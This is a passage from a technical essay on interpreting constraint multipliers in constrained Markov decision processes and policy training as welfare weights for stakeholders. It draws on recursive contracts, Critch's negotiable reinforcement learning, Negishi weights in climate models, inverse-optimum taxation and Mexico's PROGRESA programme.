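A plot of the multipliers over time shows whether they have stopped changing, but a multiplier may be flat only because it has reached an imposed limit. Ding and colleagues keep their multipliers within a fixed range, and the value of a multiplier stuck at the top of such a range is just the limit. Li and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier in their language model experiment, so the multiplier can never reach exactly zero, and a small positive value is not evidence that a floor binds. A more direct test is to raise one floor slightly, continue training until the policy settles again, and check whether the objective falls by about the multiplier times the increase.

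If a party with a positive multiplier gets clearly more or less than its floor, the multiplier cannot yet be read as a weight. What each party gets should be measured on prompts not used in training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that models trained on mathematical word problems met every threshold on the training problems but did slightly worse on the test problems. An average over prompts can also hide poor results on some of them, and Latham and Moharrami stress that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or a change in the mix of prompts.

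Developers who publish a multiplier should state its unit. If training normalised the rewards, they should also publish the standard deviations and how much these vary between prompts.

A reward model trained on people's choices between responses can learn only differences in reward. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding the same amount to a group's reward for every response to a prompt leaves the group's preferences unchanged but changes its measured welfare. If party 2's reward in the four-action problem were 1 higher for every action, every policy would meet party 2's floor of 1, and the multiplier on that floor would fall from 2 to 0. A floor therefore needs a fixed zero point. The designer can instead require a minimum improvement over the reference model, which avoids the problem but is a different guarantee.

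Errors in the reward models matter most for parties with large multipliers. If the operator's reward model is wrong by at most ε₀ and party i's by at most εᵢ, the merged reward can be wrong by up to ε₀ + Σ λᵢεᵢ. More comparisons reduce these errors only if the reward model can represent people's preferences.

**Limited policy class.** In per-step values, Paternain and colleagues' bound on the error that a limited network causes in the dual optimum is

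(B₀ + B Σ λᵢ) · ε / (1 − γ).

Here ε measures how closely the network can match any policy's action probabilities, B₀ and B are the largest magnitudes of the operator's and the other parties' rewards, and the λᵢ are the optimal multipliers for slightly higher floors. In the four-action problem, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.3 because the discount factor drops out.

The error in the multipliers can be large even when the error in the objective is small. Suppose a network can't learn when to choose B and when to choose C, so it can only mix A with a fixed blend of 60% B and 40% C. Its best policy uses the blend five sixths of the time and gives the operator 5.33 instead of 6. Party 2 now gets 1.33, which is more than its floor, so its multiplier falls from 2 to 0, while party 1's rises from 0.5 to 1.17. These are correct shadow prices for this network, but they are not welfare weights under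 which its policy is the best of all possible policies. With those weights, always choosing B would score 15.3, while the network's policy scores 10.

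## Does a party keep the same weight as events unfold?

A party keeps the same weight if its floor applies only at the start, the decision-maker sticks to the original policy, and the parties agree on the probabilities of future events. The weight can change if the decision-maker solves the problem again later, if the party has a guarantee at every date, such as a right to leave, or if the parties disagree about those probabilities.

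### Floors that hold only on average

The floors in a constrained MDP apply to expected values calculated from the starting distribution. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0, the process starts on the left with probability 3/4, and the optimal policy stays there with probability 2/3. The second party gets −1/3 on average if the process starts on the left and 1 if it starts on the right, so its overall expectation is 0, exactly its floor. Once everyone can see that the process has started on the left, the party expects −1/3, which is below its floor.

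If the decision-maker solves the problem again with the same floor, the weights change. On the left, the decision-maker has to stay to meet the floor, and staying is optimal for any weight of 1 or more on the second party. On the right, the second party is above its floor anyway, so its weight is 0. The new policies also halve the operator's expected value, from 0.5 to 0.25.

An ordinary MDP does not have this problem because it satisfies Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that whatever state the process reaches, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from there. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that with constraints on expected shares of time, even a unique optimal policy may violate this principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) preserves a form of the principle by changing the constraint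 at states the process reaches later. In the two-state example, the floor would become −1/3 on the left and 1 on the right, the values the original policy delivers from each state. The original policy is then optimal in both states, and a weight of 1 supports it in both.

In general, a party's weight stays the same as events unfold, even though its prospects change. The original policy maximises the combined reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ, which is the reward of an ordinary MDP. By Bellman's principle, the policy therefore remains optimal for the original weights from every state it can reach.

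### Changing the starting distribution

Suppose the process in the two-state example starts on the left with probability q. If q is below 1/2, the operator can always move right and still leave the second party above its floor, so the multiplier is 0. If q is between 1/2 and 1, the multiplier is 1.

As with a change in the floors, the old multipliers λᵢ and state values v(s) still give an upper bound on the operator's best value. For a new starting distribution μ′, the bound that Tercan and Ozay use is

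V\*(μ′) ≤ (1 − γ) Σ μ′(s) v(s) − Σ λᵢbᵢ.

With a multiplier of 1, v is 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so the bound is 2(1 − q). The bound is exact when q is at least 1/2. At q = 0.3, where the old multiplier no longer applies, the bound is 1.4 and the true optimum is 1.

They compared this bound with two others on 100 random problems, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. One of the other bounds limits how far the solution of the linear program can move, and the second uses the fact that the optimum is concave in the starting distribution. The table gives the median gap between each bound and the true optimum, as a percentage of the optimum. The first column is the share of the starting probability that moves to other states.

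| Probability moved | Old multipliers | Limit on movement | Concavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 0.014 | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| 50–75% | 0.048 | 3.69 | 18.7 |
| 75–100% | 0.297 | 9.11 | 61.2 |

The old policy may no longer be acceptable even when the bound on the optimum is good. In another simulation, a controller had to balance a pendulum upright while limiting its expected energy use and the time the pendulum spent under water. Tercan and Ozay computed one policy for starts near the top, one for starts near the bottom and one for a uniform start, then tested each on 100 random starting distributions. The near-top policy met both constraints and came within 0.01 of the optimum for 33 of the distributions, the near-bottom policy for 1 and the uniform-start policy for 51.

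The policy for starts near the top usually failed because it used too much energy. Balancing a pendulum that is already upright takes little energy, so the policy could waste energy in other states without raising its expected energy use above the limit. Similarly, a policy can meet a stakeholder's floor while treating that party badly in situations the designer considered unlikely, and the party bears the loss if those situations turn out to be common.

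### A right to leave

A party that can walk away at any time needs a guarantee that holds at every date, which economists call a participation constraint. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon 1998, first circulated in 1994) shows how such constraints change the parties' weights.

It is simplest here to use discounted totals instead of per-step averages. Let uᵢ,ₜ be party i's utility at date t, and let Uᵢ,ₜ be its expected total from then on:

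Uᵢ,ₜ = Eₜ[ uᵢ,ₜ + γ uᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + γ² uᵢ,ₜ₊₂ + … ].

The party stays only if this is at least Oᵢ,ₜ, the total it could get by leaving. There is one such constraint for every date and every course of events up to that date, and each has its own multiplier λᵢ,ₜ ≥ 0, measured per unit of probability and discounting. If party i starts with weight wᵢ, the Lagrangian is

E Σ γᵗ [ wᵢ uᵢ,ₜ + λᵢ,ₜ (Uᵢ,ₜ − Oᵢ,ₜ) ], summed over all parties and dates.

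The utility at date t is part of Uᵢ,ₜ, but also of the totals for all earlier dates, because the party was already counting on it then. Collecting these terms gives uᵢ,ₜ a weight of

wᵢ,ₜ = wᵢ + λᵢ,₀ + λᵢ,₁ + … + λᵢ,ₜ.

Each time a party's participation constraint binds, the multiplier is added to that party's weight, and the higher weight carries forward. Marcet and Marimon (2019) describe the accumulated multipliers as the weights in the objective of the continuation problem. Under standard conditions, the decision-maker can use the current state and weights without tracking the rest of the history.

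For example, suppose two parties with logarithmic utility and weights of 1 share one unit of a good in the last period. If neither can leave, each gets 0.5. Now suppose party 1 can leave for something that it values as much as 0.6 units. To keep it, the decision-maker must give it a share c of 0.6. The multiplier has to make this the best division:

(1 + λ₁)/c = 1/(1 − c), so λ₁ = 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 0.5.

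Party 1's weight rises to 1.5 while party 2's stays at 1, so party 1 has 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 of the total weight. If party 1 had a 20% chance of getting this outside offer, a solver for the whole problem would return a multiplier of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, before discounting. Dividing by the probability recovers the 0.5 that party 1's weight gains if the offer arrives.

### Keeping the weight after the threat has passed

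Adding a second period shows why the weight should carry forward. Suppose there is no discounting, and party 1 can leave at the start for 0.72 units now and 0.5 later, or wait and leave in the second period for 0.5. With logarithmic utility, only the product of the two amounts matters, and 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.6 × 0.6, so 0.6 units in each period is just enough to keep party 1. The multiplier is again 0.5 in the first period. In the second, party 1's constraint is slack, but it keeps its weight of 1.5 and gets 0.6.

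By then, a decision-maker with the original equal weights would rather give each party 0.5. Marcet and Marimon interpret time inconsistency as this temptation to reset the accumulated multipliers to zero. If party 1 expected a reset, it would demand 0.72 in the first period. Party 2 would then get 0.28 followed by 0.5, which is worth the same to it as about 0.374 in each period, less than the 0.4 it gets if the promise is kept. Party 1 would gain nothing from the reset.

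How long the extra weight lasts depends on the guarantee. If a constraint covers only the current period and the next, its multiplier adds weight in just those two periods.

*Dynamic Contracts* (Koeppl, 2014) applies the method to an insurer and a household with a fluctuating income. The household can leave and live on its own income, but the insurer cannot. The household's consumption rises whenever its participation constraint binds and otherwise stays constant. Once the household has received the highest possible income, its consumption never changes again.

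If both parties can leave, relative weights can move in either direction, because raising one party's weight lowers the other's relative weight. Koeppl shows that if some division with full insurance would always keep both parties from leaving, the contract converges to such a division, and that otherwise consumption keeps fluctuating.

In these models, a party's constraint binds when its income is high, because it then has the most to gain by leaving. The extra weight therefore goes to the party with the best alternative, which may be the one that needs help least. This weight is correct for predicting the division, but it reflects bargaining power more than concern for the party's welfare.

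### Flat parts of the frontier

Carrying the weights forward works only if they determine how much each party gets. They do in the example with logarithmic utility, because each pair of weights has a single best division. But where the Pareto frontier is flat, as it is in a constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions, several outcomes can tie under the right weights. Messner and Pavoni showed in 2004 that Marcet and Marimon's method can then produce policies that are suboptimal and even infeasible.

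Cole and Kubler (2011) demonstrate the problem with two periods in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*. In stakeholder terms, suppose a decision-maker owes a party at least one unit in total, can provide up to one unit per period, and loses 1 for each unit it provides. The multiplier is 1. If the decision-maker provides half a unit in the first period, it still owes another half, but the party's weight of 1 doesn't depend on how much is still owed. At that weight, the benefit of each further unit exactly equals the decision-maker's loss, so any amount from 0 to 1 is optimal in the second period. Providing nothing breaks the guarantee, and providing a whole unit is more than the decision-maker owes.

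Their repair adds a lottery at the end of each period. With one decision-maker and one other party, a flat piece of the frontier has two ends, one better for the party and one worse. The lottery picks one end, with probabilities that give the party exactly the expected value it was due, and the decision-maker carries forward both the result and the weight. In the example, the lottery would give the party one unit or nothing, each with probability 1/2. If the party also has a guarantee in the later period, even the worse end must meet it.

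With more parties, a flat piece can have more than two corners, and the lottery chooses among them. Cole and Kubler's simplified method assumes the number of corners is finite. Marimon and Werner's method of carrying promises forward requires an additional number per party but works more generally. In Bloise and Siconolfi's *A Negishi Approach to Recursive Contracts* (2022), the planner chooses current actions and a distribution of future utilities to maximise a weighted sum. This method also needs public random signals when the problem is not convex.

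### When parties disagree about the future

Up to this point, all the parties have agreed on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that if they disagree, a Pareto-optimal policy generally has to shift weight towards the party whose predictions prove better. After the observations o₁, …, oₜ, party i's weight is proportional to

wᵢ · Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ),

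where wᵢ is its starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that it assigned to these observations, given the actions taken. The policy also has to use each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party.

The proof uses an imaginary coin toss to decide both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. Party i wins with probability wᵢ, so the expected utility in this imaginary problem is the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some weights, so it is also optimal in the imaginary problem with those weights. In that problem, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each party won the toss, and these probabilities act as the weights. If the parties share beliefs, observations don't change these probabilities, so the weights stay constant, as in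 Harsanyi's theorem.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. If the weights start equal, a red cake shifts them to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and the best choice is then to give her the whole cake.

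No fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, Bob always gets the cake. If she has more than two thirds, she always gets it. In between, the robot always splits it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but one person still expects at most 20.

Small differences in accuracy compound. If Alice gives each of ten events that occur a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.5, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Multipliers on floors that each party evaluates by its own beliefs therefore give only the parties' starting weights. Critch acknowledges that it seems counterintuitive to give a party's wishes more weight because it predicted better, but he points out that without this shift, the parties would miss an agreement that both prefer at the outset.

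The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she may do better to learn from him than to bet against him. Parties may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. The weights can again leave ties, which Critch suggests removing by changing the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves.

Critch and Russell (2017) add in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets have been settled. A right to leave would limit the bets. Suppose that, after seeing the cake, Alice and Bob can each leave for a utility of 10. If the cake is green, the robot can no longer give Bob all of it for certain. It can toss a coin to decide whether to give him all of it or split it, which gives Alice an expected utility of 10 and Bob 25. Alice's participation constraint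 raises her weight from a ninth of Bob's to half of it. Before seeing the cake, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from always splitting the cake.

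## What have economists learned by reading welfare weights off decisions?

Economists have found that some standard methods implicitly give rich people's welfare more weight than poor people's, and that a programme can favour a group without giving that group's welfare extra weight. To infer weights from a decision, they assume that the decision-maker chose the best available option given their beliefs.

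### Negishi's theorem

The best-known weights of this kind come from the theory of markets. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the reciprocal of their marginal utility of income (the utility they would gain from one more unit of money).

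The proof compares two sets of first-order conditions. In a market, person i has an income Mᵢ and chooses the quantity xᵢⱼ of each good j, which has a price pⱼ. If δᵢ is the multiplier on the person's budget, the Lagrangian is

Uᵢ − δᵢ (Σ pⱼ xᵢⱼ − Mᵢ), summed over goods,

and for every good that the person buys,

∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = δᵢ pⱼ.

The multiplier δᵢ is the marginal utility of income. Now suppose that a planner ignores budgets and maximises Σ wᵢUᵢ, subject only to the total supply of each good. If pⱼ is the multiplier on the supply of good j, the planner's condition is

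wᵢ · ∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = pⱼ.

The two conditions agree if wᵢ = 1/δᵢ. Because Negishi assumes concave utilities, these conditions guarantee a maximum, so the planner with these weights chooses the market's allocation.

In a constrained MDP, the multiplier on a party's floor is that party's weight, because it converts the party's value into units of the operator's value. Here the weight is the reciprocal of the multiplier, because the constraint limits a person's money instead of guaranteeing their utility. A budget multiplier gives utility per unit of money, so its reciprocal converts utility into money.

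For example, suppose one person has 9 units of a good, another has 1, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so the budget multipliers are 1/9 and 1, and the Negishi weights are 9 and 1. A planner with those weights would keep the current division of the 10 units, while a planner with equal weights would give each person 5.

Utility floors lead to the same weights. Suppose the rich person is the operator and must guarantee the poor person the utility that 1 unit provides. Raising this floor by a small amount ε takes about ε units from the rich person, whose utility falls by about ε/9. The floor's multiplier is therefore 1/9, the ratio of the poor person's Negishi weight to the rich person's.

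Negishi wanted to prove that an equilibrium exists. For any welfare weights, the planner's solution meets every condition for an equilibrium except that some people may spend more or less than their income. Negishi defined a rule that raises the weight of anyone who underspends and lowers the weight of anyone who overspends. A fixed-point theorem shows that the rule leaves some list of weights unchanged, and at those weights every budget balances. Economists have since turned this idea into an algorithm, which resembles primal-dual training with budgets in place of floors.

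### The dispute over climate models

Negishi weights became controversial when economists used them to recommend climate policies. Integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate, and economists use many of them to find the emission cuts that maximise total welfare. If such a model has several regions and everyone's utility has equal weight, the welfare-maximising policy moves large amounts of capital from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar adds more utility where people have less. Nordhaus and Yang considered such transfers politically unrealistic and used Negishi weights to prevent them in their 1996 model, RICE.

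Stanton's *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2010) describes the usual procedure. Modellers first run the model without trade or transfers between regions. They then set each region's weight in each period to the reciprocal of its marginal utility of consumption and run the model again. An extra dollar now adds the same amount to weighted welfare in every region, so moving money between regions would not raise the total. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who argued that climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

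Stanton mainly objects that these weights preserve the existing distribution of income and treat welfare as more valuable in richer regions. Stanton also finds the models inconsistent. They assume that a dollar matters less to richer future generations than to people today, which favours postponing emission cuts, but they do not apply that principle when comparing rich and poor regions. The discount rate, which sets how much future generations count, is a well-known ethical choice in these models, but by Stanton's account most users have barely heard of Negishi weights. Stanton suggests disclosing the weights, publishing results with and without them, maximising money instead of utility, or using models that do not maximise welfare.

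William Nordhaus has defended the weights as a way to compute a market outcome. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) quotes him as saying that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". On this view, the weights are not a judgement about whose welfare matters. But a calculation with no normative force cannot by itself justify a carbon price. Lang also cites Abbott and Fenichel (2014) and Stanton, who complain that modellers rarely discuss the ethical implications openly.

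Another objection is that Stanton conceded too much by calling the recommended policies optimal in a world where redistribution is impossible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) points out that the weights distort policy even in that world. In the example with 9 units and 1 unit, suppose a flood defence costs the rich person 0.9 units and saves the poor person 0.5, and no other transfer is possible. With equal weights, the defence is worth building, because the poor person's utility rises by about 0.41 and the rich person's falls by about 0.11. With Negishi weights it is not, because the rich person's utility counts nine times as much as the poor person's.

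Lang therefore recommends choosing the welfare weights on ethical grounds and stating political limits separately, as constraints. With welfare weights wᵢ and marginal utilities uᵢ′, each region should cut emissions until

wᵢ uᵢ′ × (cost of cutting one more ton) = Σ wⱼ uⱼ′ × (damage from one more ton in region j).

Negishi weights make weighted marginal utility, wᵢuᵢ′, equal for everyone, so the best carbon price is the same everywhere and equals the total dollar damage from one more ton of emissions. Suppose that ton does $30 of damage in the global North and $20 in the global South, and a dollar is worth ten times as much utility in the South. The Negishi price is $50 in both regions. With equal welfare weights, the damage is equivalent to a loss of 30/10 + 20 = 23 dollars in the South, so the best prices are $23 in the South and $230 in the North.

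If both regions must have the same price, equal weights can raise or lower it. Let s be the North's share of the extra emission cuts that a slightly higher price would bring about. The best uniform price is then

23 / (s/10 + 1 − s).

This price is about $42 if s is 50% and $82 if s is 80%. It exceeds the Negishi price of $50 whenever s is above 60%, because the South then suffers 40% of the damage but bears less than 40% of the extra costs.

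In Lang's simulations with RICE, counting everyone equally raises the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. If prices can differ between regions, counting everyone equally makes cumulative emissions 21% lower than with Negishi weights. The uniform price rises mainly because Africa has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth. The best uniform price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States.

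The weights in RICE also differ from Negishi's own in that they change over time. These changes alter how much a region appears to value the future relative to the present. Lang cites work showing that this distorts saving and that the resulting policy is not even Pareto efficient. Negishi avoided the problem by giving each person a single weight.

### Adding up dollars

A cost-benefit analysis can imply similar weights without stating them. Economists often measure a price change's effect on a consumer by its compensating variation, the amount of money that could be taken from the consumer afterwards to leave them as well off as before. Averaging these amounts counts every dollar equally. Since a dollar usually adds less to a rich person's utility, the average gives a unit of a rich person's utility more weight than a unit of a poor person's.

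According to Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Backus and colleagues argued in 2024 that the average implies specific regressive weights, which favour people with high incomes. The result concerns a method of evaluating policies, so it is not evidence that governments set out to favour the rich.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose reporting the median alongside the average. If a price change is worth $100 to one person and costs two others $30 each, the average effect is a gain of about $13, but the median is a loss of $30. Using the median does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. The median also cannot be written as a weighted sum of fixed utilities, so it has no ordinary welfare weights to read off.

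### Inferring weights from taxes

In the inverse-optimum method, an economist assumes that existing taxes are the best possible and solves for the weights that would make them so. This reverses the calculation that starts with weights and finds the best taxes.

Let gⱼ be the value that society puts on an additional dollar for income group j, as in Saez and Stantcheva's definition of a welfare weight. Let cⱼ be what it costs the government to give the group that dollar, after people have changed how much they work and earn. If gⱼ/cⱼ were higher for one group than for another, the government could increase welfare by taxing the first group slightly less and the second slightly more. Under the best tax system, the ratios must therefore be equal:

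gⱼ = μ cⱼ for every group j,

where μ is the multiplier on the government's budget. The costs reveal the weights up to a common factor.

Suppose that giving low earners a dollar costs the government $1.20, because some of them work less and pay less tax. Giving high earners a dollar costs only $0.80, because some of them earn more and pay more tax. If the tax system is optimal, a dollar for low earners must count 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times as much as a dollar for high earners. If it counted for less, the government would redistribute less.

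The same reasoning produced the weights in the four-action problem, where the tie between A, B and C left one weight free. The tax problem has one condition for each group, so only the common factor μ is free.

These weights apply to dollars, and weights on utility can be very different. If high earners consume four times as much as low earners and utility is logarithmic, an extra dollar gives a low earner four times as much utility as it gives a high earner. A dollar weight of 1.5 on low earners relative to high earners then corresponds to a relative utility weight of 1.5/4 = 0.375.

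The calculation also depends on what the government believed about people's responses. If officials thought that a dollar for high earners cost $0.95, the taxes they set were consistent with a ratio of 1.2/0.95, or about 1.26. An economist who used the true cost of $0.80 would overestimate how much the officials favoured low earners.

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) and Hendren (2020) inferred weights from tax systems in this way, using the distortions that transfers to each household would cause. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the approach to policies that are based on many household characteristics and affect several outcomes.

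### Mexico's PROGRESA programme

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Within each eligible village, officials ranked households by a poverty score. A household may have ranked highly because it would benefit more or because its welfare counted for more, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. If two households rank equally but one would gain twice as much, the other's welfare must have twice the weight.

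Björkegren and colleagues model the value of including household i as

wᵢ · (Σ βⱼ Δᵢⱼ + α), summed over outcomes j.

Here wᵢ is household i's welfare weight, Δᵢⱼ is the programme's effect on outcome j for that household, βⱼ is the weight on outcome j, and α is the value of the payment regardless of its effects. The outcomes are consumption per person, days of illness among young children and days of school missed by older ones.

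They first estimated the programme's effects, which was possible because the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start early. On average, it raised consumption by about 16% and reduced illness by 0.165 days per child, with little effect on school attendance. They then searched for the weights most likely to produce the observed ranking of 7,767 households, allowing for random errors in the ranking.

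The data cannot identify both kinds of weight without a further assumption. If every characteristic could affect a household's weight, household weights alone could explain the ranking, with every βⱼ set to zero, much as Hu and Chen could find individual weights to justify a classifier's decisions. The researchers therefore assumed that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, could affect how much a household benefited but not how much its welfare counted. If officials did weight households differently because of those characteristics, the estimates would be wrong.

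The next table gives the estimates as factors. A factor of 0.84 means a household with the characteristic has 0.84 times the weight of an otherwise identical household without it. The first two columns show weights inferred from the 1999 ranking and from the revised 2003 score. The third shows the median answers from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, who chose between hypothetical households.

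| Characteristic | 1999 ranking | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head of household ten years older | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Head of household finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The 1999 ranking gave indigenous households much higher priority than similar non-indigenous households, by a factor of about 1.8 on the model's scale. But the payments also raised indigenous households' consumption by more, which more than accounted for their priority. With equal welfare weights, the factor would have been about 7.3.

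The evidence that indigenous households' weight was below 1 is less secure. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only whether each household was eligible, the estimated weight rose above 1. Relative to the other weights, it was still smaller than the ranking suggested. The safer conclusion is that the ranking exaggerates how much the policy valued these households' welfare.

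Björkegren and colleagues describe the policy's weights as similar to residents' preferences. Both mostly raise or lower a household's weight for the same characteristics, but often by different amounts. The 1999 ranking roughly halves a household's weight if its head finished middle school, while residents would reduce it by only 6%. The 2003 weights are closer to residents' answers for every characteristic in the table. The survey took place more than two decades after the ranking, so it cannot show what Mexicans wanted at the time.

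### Weights on outcomes

The outcome weights need a different interpretation, because households choose how to spend the money. If a household already makes the best choices by its own preferences, a small shift in spending from one use to another leaves its utility unchanged. Weights that matched the household's preferences would therefore count the payment itself and add nothing for particular purchases. A non-zero βⱼ on such an outcome measures how much more, or less, the policy values it than the household does.

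By this measure, the 1999 ranking was paternalistic. It implied a higher value for consumption than households' own, and the researchers firmly rejected the hypothesis that it matched households' values on all three outcomes. About 55% of the programme's estimated value came from the payment regardless of its effects, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling. This is surprising because the programme's stated aims were to improve children's health and education.

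Residents also supported some paternalism, but they put more weight on health and schooling than was implied by the ranking. Using their preferences for both households and outcomes would have raised average consumption slightly and reduced illness and school absences. A policy aimed only at school attendance would have given priority to richer households, because the payments improved their children's attendance more.

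### When a decision is not optimal

PROGRESA's officials classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score to predict that classification from characteristics such as housing and occupation. The score predicted poverty, not who would benefit most. The researchers estimated the benefits from a survey in November 1999, after the first payments. Officials did not choose the ranking by maximising the model's welfare function, so the inferred weights show which values would justify the ranking, but officials may never have held those values.

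Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences implied by a policy can differ from the policymaker's own if the policymaker had different beliefs about its effects. They suggest using the method to correct policies as well as to audit them. If officials learn that their ranking implies a low weight on indigenous households and disagree with that weight, they can change the ranking.

When an exact solver computes a policy, its model specifies the beliefs behind the decision, and the dual bound proves that the policy is optimal under those beliefs. But if the model is wrong about what happens or how much the parties value it, the policy may not actually be optimal for the weights inferred from it, or for any reasonable weights.

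Suppose B in the four-action problem gives party 1 only 4 units, but the solver models it as giving 8. The solver still chooses 25% A, 50% B and 25% C and reports a multiplier of 0.5 for party 1. Party 1 now gets 2 units, half its floor. An economist who knew the true rewards and assumed the mix was optimal would set 10 = 6 + 4w₁ and infer a weight of 1. The solver's error would therefore make party 1 seem twice as important to the decision-maker.

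A different error in the model can make the decision-maker look malicious. Suppose the model is right about B, but D actually gives the operator 5 instead of 1. A policy of 25% A, 25% B and 50% D would then give the operator 6.5 and parties 1, 2 and 3 values of 4, 1 and 6. The solver's mix gives the operator 6 and the parties 4, 1 and 3, so it is worse for the operator and party 3 and no better for anyone. No non-negative weights can justify it. To make it optimal with the operator's weight at 1, an economist would have to give party 3 a weight of −1/6 or lower, as if the decision-maker wanted to harm party 3, when the model had only undervalued D.

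## Can the weights of different parties be compared?

Comparing the weights of different parties requires a common scale for their welfare, and the constrained problem does not supply one. Economists have proposed several scales, each involving a value judgement. The weights also depend on who sets the floors, and can mislead anyone who uses them to judge a large policy change.

### Changing the units

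In the four-action problem, party 2's multiplier is 2 and party 1's is 0.5, so party 2 seems to have four times party 1's weight. But if we record party 2's rewards in units a tenth the size, C gives it 40 units instead of 4, D gives it 20 instead of 2, and its floor is 10 instead of 1. Raising that floor by one new unit reduces the operator's reward by a tenth as much as raising it by one old unit, so party 2's multiplier falls to 0.2, which is less than party 1's.

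| | Original units | Finer units for party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 2's multiplier | 2 | 0.2 |
| Party 2's multiplier divided by party 1's | 4 | 0.4 |
| Shares of A, B and C | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Operator's value | 6 | 6 |
| Operator's gain from dropping party 2's floor | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying a party's rewards and floor by c divides its multiplier by c. A multiplier of zero stays zero, so the choice of units cannot change which floors bind. It also cannot change how much the operator gives up to meet a guarantee, because the guarantee contains c times as many units and the operator gives up 1/c as much for each. Changing the operator's units rescales all the multipliers by the same factor and does not change their ratios.

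The ratio of 4 therefore means that giving party 2 one more unit reduces the operator's objective by as much as giving party 1 four more units. If both parties' rewards are hours of electricity, the ratio meaningfully compares the reduction per hour for each party, but an hour may matter much more to one household than to another.

Comparing percentage increases avoids the problem only if each party's reward scale has a meaningful zero. Raising either party's floor by 1% costs the operator the same amount, since 0.5 × 0.04 = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. But if party 2's reward from every action were 9 higher and its floor were 10 instead of 1, the policy and the multiplier would be the same, and a 1% increase in the floor would cost 0.2.

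The parties' choices do not determine whether their weights can be compared. Under expected utility theory, a person's choices between lotteries determine their utility function except for its zero and its unit, much as temperature can be measured in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### Dividing by the range of outcomes

One way to set the unit of utility is to give each party's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive the rule of adding up these utilities from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

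To convert a multiplier to this scale, we multiply it by the width of the party's payoff range. Party 1's payoffs run from 0 to 8 and party 2's from 0 to 4, so their weights become 0.5 × 8 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. The operator's payoffs run from 1 to 10, so its weight becomes 1 × 9 = 9. Before the conversion, party 2's weight was four times party 1's and double the operator's. It is now twice party 1's and slightly less than the operator's.

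These figures do not change with the units, and the method needs no information beyond the rewards. But the figures do depend on which options are on the list. Suppose a fifth action gives 1 to the operator, 17 to party 1 and nothing to the others. Its combined reward is 1 + 0.5 × 17 = 9.5, less than the 10 from A, B and C, so the optimal policy never uses it and the multipliers stay the same. Yet party 1's range is now 17, so its weight rises to 8.5 and now exceeds party 2's.

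Excluding outcomes that break another party's floor changes the weights again. Party 1 can then get between 0 and 6 and party 2 between 0 and 2, so their weights are 3 and 4.

Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence. They argue that if comparisons between people must rest on preferences, the only evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does is how both compare x and y with other alternatives. They conclude that Arrow's requirement that irrelevant alternatives make no difference must be dropped. A separate objection is that the method treats every party's range as equally important. A household that risks losing its heating gets the same range, from 0 to 1, as one that risks losing its garden lights.

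### Counting noticeable differences

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, propose the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can reliably detect, as a unit that does not depend on the list of options. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that such differences should count equally for everyone.

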